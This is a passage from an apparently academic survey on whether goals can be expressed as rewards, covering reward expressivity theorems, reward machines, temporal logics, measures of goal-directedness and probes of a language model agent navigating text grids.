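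Translating between policies and plans has the same limitation. Suppose one delivery robot has a reward for reaching cell 4, and another has only a penalty for entering the stairwell. Both may have the policy of always going right, and the i-plan `right; right` from cell 2 obeys that policy, so nobody could tell the robots apart in this corridor.

Suppose builders close the way from cell 3 to cell 4 and open a detour where a robot has a 10% chance of falling down the stairs. If a planner solves both problems again, the first robot takes the detour and the second stays where it is. Neither the old policy nor the i-plan contains the reward that made moving right worthwhile, so neither can be used to choose between these responses.

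## Which goals cannot be written as a reward?

Some goals don't fit any reward function over the states of the model, although the corridor example makes rewards look like a good way to record a goal. When builders closed the corridor, the planner used the reward for reaching cell 4 to send its robot round the detour, which it couldn't have done with only the old policy or the old plan.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising a single quantity, the expected total of the rewards an agent receives (Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the hypothesis among their field's dogmas. Nobody can prove or refute it without first defining exactly what a goal is.

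### Tasks as sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, each of which gives one action per state. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the starting state and no other policy is. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the latest state, action and next state. The paper proves that some pairs of environment and task have no such reward function.

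A small example is enough to prove this. Suppose a robot visits rooms A and B in turn, whatever it does, and leaves a red or a blue parcel at each visit. The designer wants the two rooms to get different colours and doesn't mind which room gets which. The state records only the room. Starting in room A, a policy π has the value

$$V^{\pi}=\underbrace{\frac{R(A,\pi(A))}{1-\gamma^{2}}}_{f(\pi(A))}+\underbrace{\frac{\gamma\,R(B,\pi(B))}{1-\gamma^{2}}}_{g(\pi(B))}$$

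The first term depends only on the colour in room A and the second only on the colour in room B.

| Room A | Room B | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | f(red) + g(blue) | yes |
| blue | red | f(blue) + g(red) | yes |
| red | red | f(red) + g(red) | no |
| blue | blue | f(blue) + g(blue) | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to f(red) + f(blue) + g(red) + g(blue), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, because the first sum would then be larger than the second.

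This argument holds even if the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that every acceptable policy be better than every unacceptable one, and a reward can express some other tasks only under this requirement. Suppose the designer wants at least one room to get red parcels. A reward of 1 for each red parcel meets the weaker requirement, because only the policy of leaving blue parcels in both rooms earns nothing. But any reward function that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the fourth just as good.

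Another example in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. The right action in one square depends on what the robot does in the others, and a reward for the current square can't depend on those other actions. The paper also counts as inexpressible some tasks that distinguish between policies differing only in a state the robot never reaches. This failure is less interesting because the robot behaves identically under both policies.

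The original theorem is only that some finite environments have a task that no reward can express, but Abel and Ho restate it as if every finite environment had one. In an environment with one state, for example, the designer can express any task by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

### How much the theorem matters

The designer of the two-room task can get acceptable behaviour by picking one of the two arrangements. A reward of 1 for red in room A and 1 for blue in room B makes the robot use different colours. The only loss is that the reward no longer treats the two arrangements as equally good, which can matter later. If the robot runs out of red parcels for room A, it will leave blue ones in both rooms, although red in room B would have satisfied the designer.

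A reward function can also fit a task in one environment but not in another. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two buttons. In the first environment, the first button keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other state. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. The task is to press the first button in the first state and the second button in the second state. This takes the agent to the first state and keeps it there in the first environment, but takes it to the second state and keeps it there in the second environment, so no single reward that depends only on the state works in both. The example depends on that restriction, since a reward for pressing the correct button in each state would work in both.

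We can determine whether a task is expressible by solving linear inequalities. A policy's value is the sum, over states and actions, of each reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. The policy determines these numbers, so each requirement that one policy be better than another is linear in the rewards. Abel and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with each other and with the unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state. Their algorithm then finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the input. But the input includes a list of the acceptable policies, which can be very long for a task such as "stay out of the stairwell".

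They ran this test on 200 random tasks in each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and the weaker requirement made clearly more tasks expressible. These results show that inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases, but not how common they are in practice, because designers don't choose acceptable policies at random.

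In a second experiment, a Q-learner had to cross a small grid with a goal and a fire, where moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they moved at a right angle to it and relied on slips to make progress. With a reward function the program had designed for this task, the learner soon found an acceptable policy. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because those rewards make other policies optimal.

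### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining goals as policies because this leaves the agent little to work out. They define a goal as a preference over *histories* (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries on histories. They prove that a Markov reward function can represent such a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

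| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on whether a late parcel is worse than a scuffed wall |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring the hallway to the lift, the lift to the ramp and the ramp to the hallway |
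| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Minimising cost with at most a 5% chance of failure |
| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Putting success before any saving in cost |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting different colours in the two rooms |

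Given the utility function u that the first four conditions guarantee, the fifth says that for any experience t and any histories h and h′ that might follow it,

$$u(t\cdot h)-u(t\cdot h')=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(h)-u(h')\big]$$

where t·h is the history that starts with t and continues with h. If h′ is the empty history, with utility zero, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, this becomes u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). That is the familiar sum of an immediate reward and a discounted future, except that the discount factor may vary from one experience to another.

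The two-room task breaks the fifth condition because the factor can't be negative. The designer prefers blue in room B after red in room A, so blue in room B must be better than red when considered alone. But the designer prefers red in room B after blue in room A, so red must also be better than blue, which is a contradiction.

The first four conditions are enough to express a goal as a reward if the reward may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues then define the reward for an experience as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. So a goal that breaks only the fifth condition still has a reward function, but that function is not Markov over the original states. The GUBS criterion for trading off success against cost is usually such a goal, which is why its planner has to keep track of the cost already incurred.

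Memory doesn't help with a goal that breaks independence. In the earlier example, route P costs 20 and fails 1% of the time, while route Q costs 5 and fails 10% of the time. If failure is capped at 5%, P is better because Q isn't allowed. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen route and a third route that costs 30 and never fails. Choosing Q then gives a 5% failure rate and an average cost of 17.5, while choosing P gives a 0.5% failure rate and an average cost of 25. Both choices are allowed, so Q is now better because its average cost is lower.

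A penalty of about 167 for failure makes the best lottery between P and Q optimal, but it also makes P, Q and every other lottery between them equally good, including those that exceed the cap. The designer therefore cannot find a penalty that makes only the best lottery optimal.

Bounds like this cap can also express goals that a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the two-room problem with two rewards and a minimum for each, which amounts to setting a lower and an upper limit on the discounted number of blue parcels. With γ = 0.9, that number is 10 if both rooms get blue, 0 if both get red, and about 5.3 or 4.7 if only one room gets blue, so only the two acceptable policies keep it between 2 and 8. Miura proves that enough such bounds can express any set of acceptable policies that each give one action per state, provided that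 no unacceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an acceptable one does. However, this may require as many bounds as there are unacceptable policies.

Attitudes to risk are harder to classify. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If its score is its average total minus a large enough multiple of the variance, it does best to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth condition and suggest recording the first payment in the state. A reward function can then produce the right choice, but the score also violates independence. If the multiple is 3, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but an even chance of 1 or 0 is worse than a certain 0 because it scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

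The theorem settles which preferences a Markov reward can represent, but not whether every goal worth having meets the five conditions. For example, a designer who insists on a cap for injuries has a goal that does not meet them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) nevertheless treats the theorem as having settled the reward hypothesis.

### Goals about the past

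Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 2 and must fetch a key from cell 1 and then go to cell 4, which is terminal only once the robot has the key. As with the letter and the parcel, the robot has to go left from cell 2 to get the key and right from cell 2 after that, so every policy that gives one action per cell fails. With discounting, every reward function over the cells has an optimal policy that gives one action per cell, so every such reward function makes at least one failing policy optimal.

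The usual fix is to add memory to the state, as with the bit that recorded a first delivery. A *reward machine* does this systematically. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a device with finitely many states of its own, which changes state when certain events occur and determines the reward for each move. The corridor task needs two such states, u₀ before the robot has the key and u₁ afterwards.

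| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | robot enters cell 1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | robot enters cell 4 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | robot enters cell 4 | end | 1 |
| u₀ or u₁ | robot enters the stairwell | end | 0 |

All other moves leave the machine state unchanged and earn nothing. The planner treats each pair of a cell and a machine state as one state of an ordinary MDP. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values and actions are:

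| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no key | does not occur | 0.73, left | 0.66, left | 0.59, left |
| u₁, key | 0.81, right | 0.9, right | 1, right | end |

Adding memory to the state also solves the two-room problem. If the state includes the colour of the last parcel, a reward of 1 for leaving a parcel of a different colour makes every optimal policy alternate colours. If room A can then only get blue, the robot leaves red in room B.

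Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, had already automated this repair. Their designer describes the wanted behaviour in a temporal logic, a logic with operators for time, and attaches a number to each formula. The robot receives that number whenever the formula is true. For the key task, the formula is

$$\mathrm{at}(4)\wedge\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{at}(1)$$

where ⧫ means "now or at some earlier time". The operators look only at the past because a reward should depend on what has already happened.

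Small changes to a formula can change the goal. If the designer rewards "coffee delivered", the robot earns the reward at every step where the formula is true, so it does best to keep it true. Adding "and not delivered at any earlier step" limits the reward to the first delivery. Several formulas together can reward speed. Suppose delivery earns r₁ if someone asked for the coffee one step ago, r₂ if within the last two steps and r₃ if within the last three. The robot then earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃ for delivering after one step, r₂ + r₃ after two and r₃ after three.

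To build the ordinary MDP, the algorithm works backwards from each formula to what must have been true one step earlier, and labels the states with only those facts. This usually takes few labels. But if a reward depends on whether the robot was in a doorway exactly n steps ago, the labels must record which of the last n steps it spent there, so each state can need up to 2ⁿ labels. No other encoding avoids this, because all of those distinctions can affect later rewards.

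A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it can distinguish only between histories that a finite set of regular expressions (patterns used in text searches) can tell apart. It could reward a robot for bringing back exactly three empty crates after delivering three full ones, but not for bringing back as many as it delivered if that number has no upper limit.

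### Comparing goal languages

Most temporal logics used for planning describe the future. In *linear temporal logic* (LTL), the key task is ◇(at(1) ∧ ◇at(4)), which means that the robot will at some time be in cell 1 and, at that time or later, in cell 4. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls such a formula declarative, because it specifies what should happen, and a reward machine procedural, because it specifies how to give rewards. LTL can also describe endless behaviour, such as returning to the charger again and again, which no finite part of a run can confirm.

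An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so a policy's score is its probability of making the formula true. Discounted rewards can't reproduce even the score for "reach cell 4 eventually". Suppose that at each step a robot in cell 3 moves to cell 4 with probability p and otherwise waits. Its score is 1 for any p above zero and 0 when p is zero. A discounted value changes continuously with p, so it can't jump like this at zero. A reward without discounting can reproduce this score, and Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows for one because it lets γ equal 1.

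Results about expressiveness therefore depend on what counts as a reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines 17 ways to specify an objective and compares every pair. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. By this standard, LTL, reward machines and average reward per step can each express tasks that the other two can't. Some of the 17 can express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

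A designer who only cares about the best policy doesn't need a reward that matches a whole ranking of policies. Subramani and colleagues defend this stricter standard, arguing that training often stops short of the best policy, so how the reward ranks the others also matters.

Abel and Ho compare goal languages by what they express and what computation they permit. One criterion is whether a language supports *dynamic programming*, the family of methods that includes value iteration.

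| Goal language | Computation it permits | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | dynamic programming | the baseline |
| Average reward | dynamic programming | more than the baseline |
| First-order logic | dynamic programming, and combining goals as logical statements | the same as the baseline |
| Temporal logic | dynamic programming, and combining goals as logical statements | more, including goals about time |
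| Programs that produce rewards | depends on the program | more, including goals about time |

The table shows which methods apply but not how much computation they require. Temporal logic supports dynamic programming only after someone adds the memory to the state, and Bacchus and colleagues' doorway example shows how demanding that can be.

Some languages also make it easier than others to combine goals. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has to collect three cheeses, and averaging two optimal behaviours doesn't give the optimal behaviour for the combined goal. The same happens in the corridor if the robot has to deliver a letter to cell 1 and a parcel to cell 4. The best policy for the letter goes left, and the best one for the parcel goes right. Half the time, a robot that averages them by choosing left or right with equal probability at every step falls down the stairs before finishing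 both deliveries. A planner that combines the goals before planning makes both deliveries every time.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress. It argues that nobody knows how to break the value function of a large problem with rare rewards, such as a *Zelda* video game, into reusable parts. This is an objection to planning with rewards rather than to the hypothesis itself, since a reward function can express a goal and still be hard to plan with.

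### What this means for BDI goals

A BDI goal can refer to history directly. In a logic like Rao and Georgeff's, the designer can write the key task as a single formula, without inventing a reward or enlarging a state space. But an interpreter like CAN's tests a success condition against the agent's current beliefs. To run the task, the program therefore needs a belief that the robot has fetched the key, which serves the same purpose as the machine state u₁.

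Without preferences, though, logical goals don't determine how to trade one thing for another, which is why the goal of delivery alone wasn't enough to choose between routes P and Q. If the robot has time to deliver only the letter or only the parcel, the two goals give it no basis for choosing which delivery to give up. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, such a set of goals violates completeness.

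A programmer can fill this gap with a strict order of priority, but this breaks continuity, because the robot would then give up any number of letters for the slightest improvement in its chance of delivering the parcel. Weights avoid this problem. If the programmer gives the letter's formula a weight of 1 and the parcel's a weight of 3, as Bacchus and colleagues' method allows, the robot will give up a guaranteed letter delivery to try for the parcel only if its chance of delivering the parcel is above one third.

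## In what sense is a reward-maximising planner goal-directed?

Every individual policy is optimal for some reward function, although some sets of acceptable policies can't be expressed by any reward function. If a designer gives a reward of 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for every other action, that policy is the only one that is optimal from every state. So a robot that follows a table of moves chosen by rolling dice maximises a reward, just as a parcel-delivery robot does. The *triviality problem* is that every policy maximises some reward, so maximising one can't be what makes a planner goal-directed.

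Restricting rewards to states doesn't solve the problem in the corridor. A robot might go right in cell 2 and left in cell 3, but walk into the stairwell from cell 1. With γ = 0.9, this is the only optimal policy if the reward is 10 for entering cell 0, −10 for entering cell 1, 1 for entering cell 3 and 0 for every other move. Other rewards of this kind can make any of the other seven policies the only optimal one.

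One possible solution is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Saying that the delivery robot "wants to reach cell 4" helps, because this short description predicts three moves. The rewards of 10, −10 and 1 don't help, because nobody could have found them without already knowing the policy.

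Another option is to call a system goal-directed only if it contains a representation of the goal that guides its actions. A BDI agent with at(4) among its goals meets this standard if its interpreter uses that goal to choose plans. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) connects this standard with the tradition in the philosophy of action that treats reasons as causes. Under the intentional stance, a reason is only the best explanation that someone could give for an action, and several explanations can be equally good.

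### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function (here, a total of rewards) than by guessing at random.

This requires a prediction for agents that pursue the goal imperfectly. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. In an MDP, these are the *soft-optimal* policies

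$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\beta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\beta(s,a')\big)}$$

The values Q_β resemble those in Q-learning, except that the smoother expression (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_β) replaces the maximum over the next actions. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. It chooses at random if β is 0 and approaches optimal behaviour as β grows. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

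$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

where |A| is the number of available actions. The first logarithm measures how well the soft-optimal policy predicts each action, and the second does the same for a random guess.

Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which also gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. The expected logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with log ½ ≈ −0.69 for a uniform prediction, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

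Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. Reversing their sign doesn't change it either, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. They note that users could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

If nobody knows the agent's utility function, a program can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score, but this search can't always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore also seem to have one for tomorrow. The measure based on reaching probabilities similarly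 treated cell 3 as a goal.

### Why easier goals score lower

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

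In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any reward on squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares. A reward for those squares alone predicts its route just as well, and fewer policies would earn it. With one goal square, the search should have scored at least as high as the true reward. It scored lower because it trains a neural network, which may not find the best reward function.

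In another experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise. With ε = 0.1, it scored only 2.4 for the true reward, although the search found another reward function with a score of 26.1. This is probably because soft-optimal policies rarely make mistakes that lose much reward, whereas this agent was as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent that pursues the goal most of the time can therefore still score low if its mistakes differ from those of a soft-optimal policy.

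The score also depends heavily on which variables the user chooses. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. But if the user leaves out the variable the agent is actually optimising, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in the first state and then spend the rest of their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues add that computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation for large problems.

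### Counting the rewards that fit

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) address the triviality problem by comparing how often a policy results from optimising a randomly chosen reward function with how often it results from choosing a policy at random. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some are optimal for many more than others. One version of the comparison uses *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in most states.

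For the corridor, suppose we draw one of the five cells at random, give a reward of 1 each time the robot enters it, and pick an optimal policy, breaking ties at random. This produces "always go right" one time in five. Picking one of the eight policies at random would produce it one time in eight, so its score is 1.6. The robot that walks into the stairwell from cell 1 and otherwise goes back and forth scores 0, because its policy isn't optimal for any choice of rewarded cell.

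This matches intuition better than "maximises a reward", but the score depends on which rewards we draw. A robot that goes right in cells 1 and 2 and left in cell 3 scores 2.4, more than the delivery robot. Its policy is the best way to keep re-entering cell 3 and one of the two best ways to keep re-entering cell 2. If we drew rewards only from the two terminal cells, it would score 0.

Exact calculation is impractical for large systems, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate the ratio. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from every token. The classifier learned to tell these copies apart by their internal activations, and could still do so after fine-tuning on a different set of problems. This is evidence that sparse training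 leaves a trace, but calling that trace goal-directedness requires a further assumption.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and several of their examples are variations on the mouse example. If the grid contains no cheese, no route is better than another for finding it, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.

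MacDermott and colleagues address the problem of the missing cheese by proving that an agent scores zero for goal-directedness towards any utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this covers the black hole case, because the mouse makes choices there. But the proof still applies, since it only requires every policy to have the same expected utility. The prediction that assumes least is then a random policy, which predicts the mouse's choices no better than guessing, so the mouse scores zero.

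Rajcic and Søgaard also object that zero is the highest score available in the empty grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed there. This is true, but it only means that the behaviour provides no evidence about the agent's goals. A BDI agent in the empty grid could still have the goal of finding cheese, and looking inside the agent would reveal that goal even though no behavioural measure could detect it.

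Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and its route is the same in each case. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese for other food, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this when they say that the score is relative to the chosen variables. But the score isn't arbitrary, because anyone who uses the same variables and utility function will get 0.19 for the mouse.

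Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard models have a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, the modeller can treat it as part of the environment. The objection applies when both mice keep adapting to each other.

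Looking inside a system to find its goal is also difficult, because different systems can pursue the same goal with different internal structures. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to identify the task from the raw weights did no better than chance. This suggests that we shouldn't expect a goal to look the same in every network. It doesn't rule out detecting a goal within one network, where a researcher can study how the activations change with the task.

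Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if their users make the assumptions clear. On that reading, they disagree with MacDermott and colleagues less about how to use the score than about whether it measures a property of the agent.

### A planner and a trained policy

An online planner is arguably goal-directed in both senses. Its behaviour can be predicted from its rewards, and it uses those rewards, together with the transition probabilities, whenever it searches for an action. If someone changes the reward for entering cell 4 from 1 to −1, the planner stops going there after its next search. However, it represents the reward function and doesn't store "Deliver the parcel" as a separate item. That goal has to be worked out from the rewards, the transitions and γ.

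A trained policy may contain no reward. During training, the rewards strengthened some actions and weakened others, but the finished policy only maps states to actions. If someone changes the reward for cell 4 to −1, the robot keeps delivering parcels until further training changes its policy. The same applies to a robot that looks up its actions in a table computed by value iteration, since only the solver used the rewards.

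This matters most when circumstances change. A policy trained only in the corridor would behave the same way whether it had learned "go to the delivery point" or "go right". If someone moves the delivery point to cell 1, a planner given the new rewards turns round, but the trained policy may still go right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes to the environment could distinguish true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit the original environment, but they leave this to future work.

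### Does a rewarded outcome count as desired?

Courts face a version of this question if an algorithm causes harm. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses mainly British and American criminal law to define when an algorithm directly intends a result. The algorithm must have had an alternative action, be able to observe the result, and foresee that its action could cause it. It must also aim at the result, either explicitly, by desiring it, or implicitly, by choosing an action it estimates is more likely to cause the result than some alternative. The result needn't be probable, since an assassin who takes a very long shot still intends to kill.

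The implicit clause seems too broad. When builders closed the corridor, the delivery robot took a detour with a 10% chance of falling down the stairs, although it could have stayed where it was. If it foresaw that risk, it meets every condition for directly intending to fall. Ashton defends the clause as a description of how courts infer aims from actions, and warns that it needs care. But taking a foreseen risk to achieve something else is closer to what the law calls recklessness.

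Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, propose a direct link between reward and desire in *model-free* agents, which learn by trial and error without a model of what their actions do. The paper starts from the legal scholar R. A. Duff's definition, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin argue that if an agent receives more reward for one outcome than for others, we could plausibly say that it desires that outcome. Training then makes the actions that lead to it more likely, which could stand in for the belief.

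Ashton and Franklin compare a model-free agent with "System 1", fast, intuitive human thinking, though they note that psychologists dispute whether thinking divides into two systems. People often act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. But Ashton and Franklin admit they may be stretching the idea of belief too far, since a model-free agent can't predict what its action will do. They conclude that such an agent may count as intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it.

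That is a weak kind of desire, because it is partly a fact about the agent's history. Suppose training rewarded one robot for deliveries and penalised another for entering the stairwell, and both learned the policy of always going right. On this view they have different desires, even if their programs are now identical. That difference may help a court that wants to know how a harmful policy came about, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what the robots will do next.

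Ashton and Franklin also suggest a test based on disappointment, which some agents could pass on their own. A Q-learner that still has its value estimates expects a reward of 1 when it moves right from cell 3. If the delivery point has gone, it receives 0, and the difference registers as an error. A policy that stores only actions can't pass this test on its own, because it has no expected reward to compare with the one it receives.

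Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a sharper test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In the test's simplest form, an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would become just as good for the agent once guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose the delivery robot in cell 1 were guaranteed to deliver the parcel just as soon by moving left. Moving left would then be as good as moving right, so the robot intends the delivery. If the guarantee were only that moving left wouldn't take it into the stairwell, moving right would still be better because it leads to an earlier delivery. For the robot whose only reward is a penalty for the stairwell, the second guarantee would make the two moves equally good.

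The test therefore distinguishes between two robots that behave identically. It also distinguishes the filling from the pain, because a patient whose tooth would hurt anyway still has reason to see the dentist. Applying the test requires either knowing the agent's utility function and beliefs or being able to change the environment and watch the agent adapt. Ward and colleagues prove that these two approaches agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it still acts optimally after such changes. A planner can do this if it receives the new transition probabilities, but a finished policy can't unless its training already covered the change.

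### Looking inside a language model agent

An agent built on a language model usually receives its goal as text input rather than as a reward it consults. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the behaviour and internal activations of such an agent, built on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to walk to a goal square on fully visible grids drawn in text. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

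The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open spaces to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always completed the subgoal of fetching the key and then reached the goal.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model associates keys with progress in games. Under the intentional stance, saying that the agent wants to collect keys would slightly improve our predictions, although nobody gave it that goal.

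To examine the model's internal representations, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict what each square contains from the model's activations. Before the model had written out its reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, compared with only 39.1% for a linear probe. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but it identified walls less clearly.

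These decoded maps make it possible to test whether a wrong move would have been right if the agent's picture of the grid were accurate, which behaviour alone can't show. On average, 57.9% of the agent's suboptimal moves were optimal on the map the probe had decoded. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would match such a map by chance, since two of the four moves are often optimal in open space. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded one, at about 87% compared with 82.5%, so the probe must have missed information that the model was using. Allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the goal made the decoded grid fit better than the true one, but it also made it easier for any move to count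 as optimal.

Another set of probes predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. The best probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning were more informative, though the best probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the layout of the grid to the next move.

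The inner standard requires a representation that guides action, and the evidence for guidance is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice of action changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes could decode the map had no effect. The probes show that those positions contain the information, but not that the model uses it from there.

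### What competence at many goals implies

Proofs can establish what some agents must contain without any probes. Richens and colleagues, for example, proved that a goal-conditioned policy reveals the transition probabilities if it is competent at enough goals. In the proof, the agent's choice between two goals is in effect a bet on how often a move will succeed. Suppose a move works 90% of the time, and the agent can choose between the goals "at most k successes in 50 tries" and "more than k". A competent agent prefers "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" at k = 45, which reveals a success rate of about 45/50.

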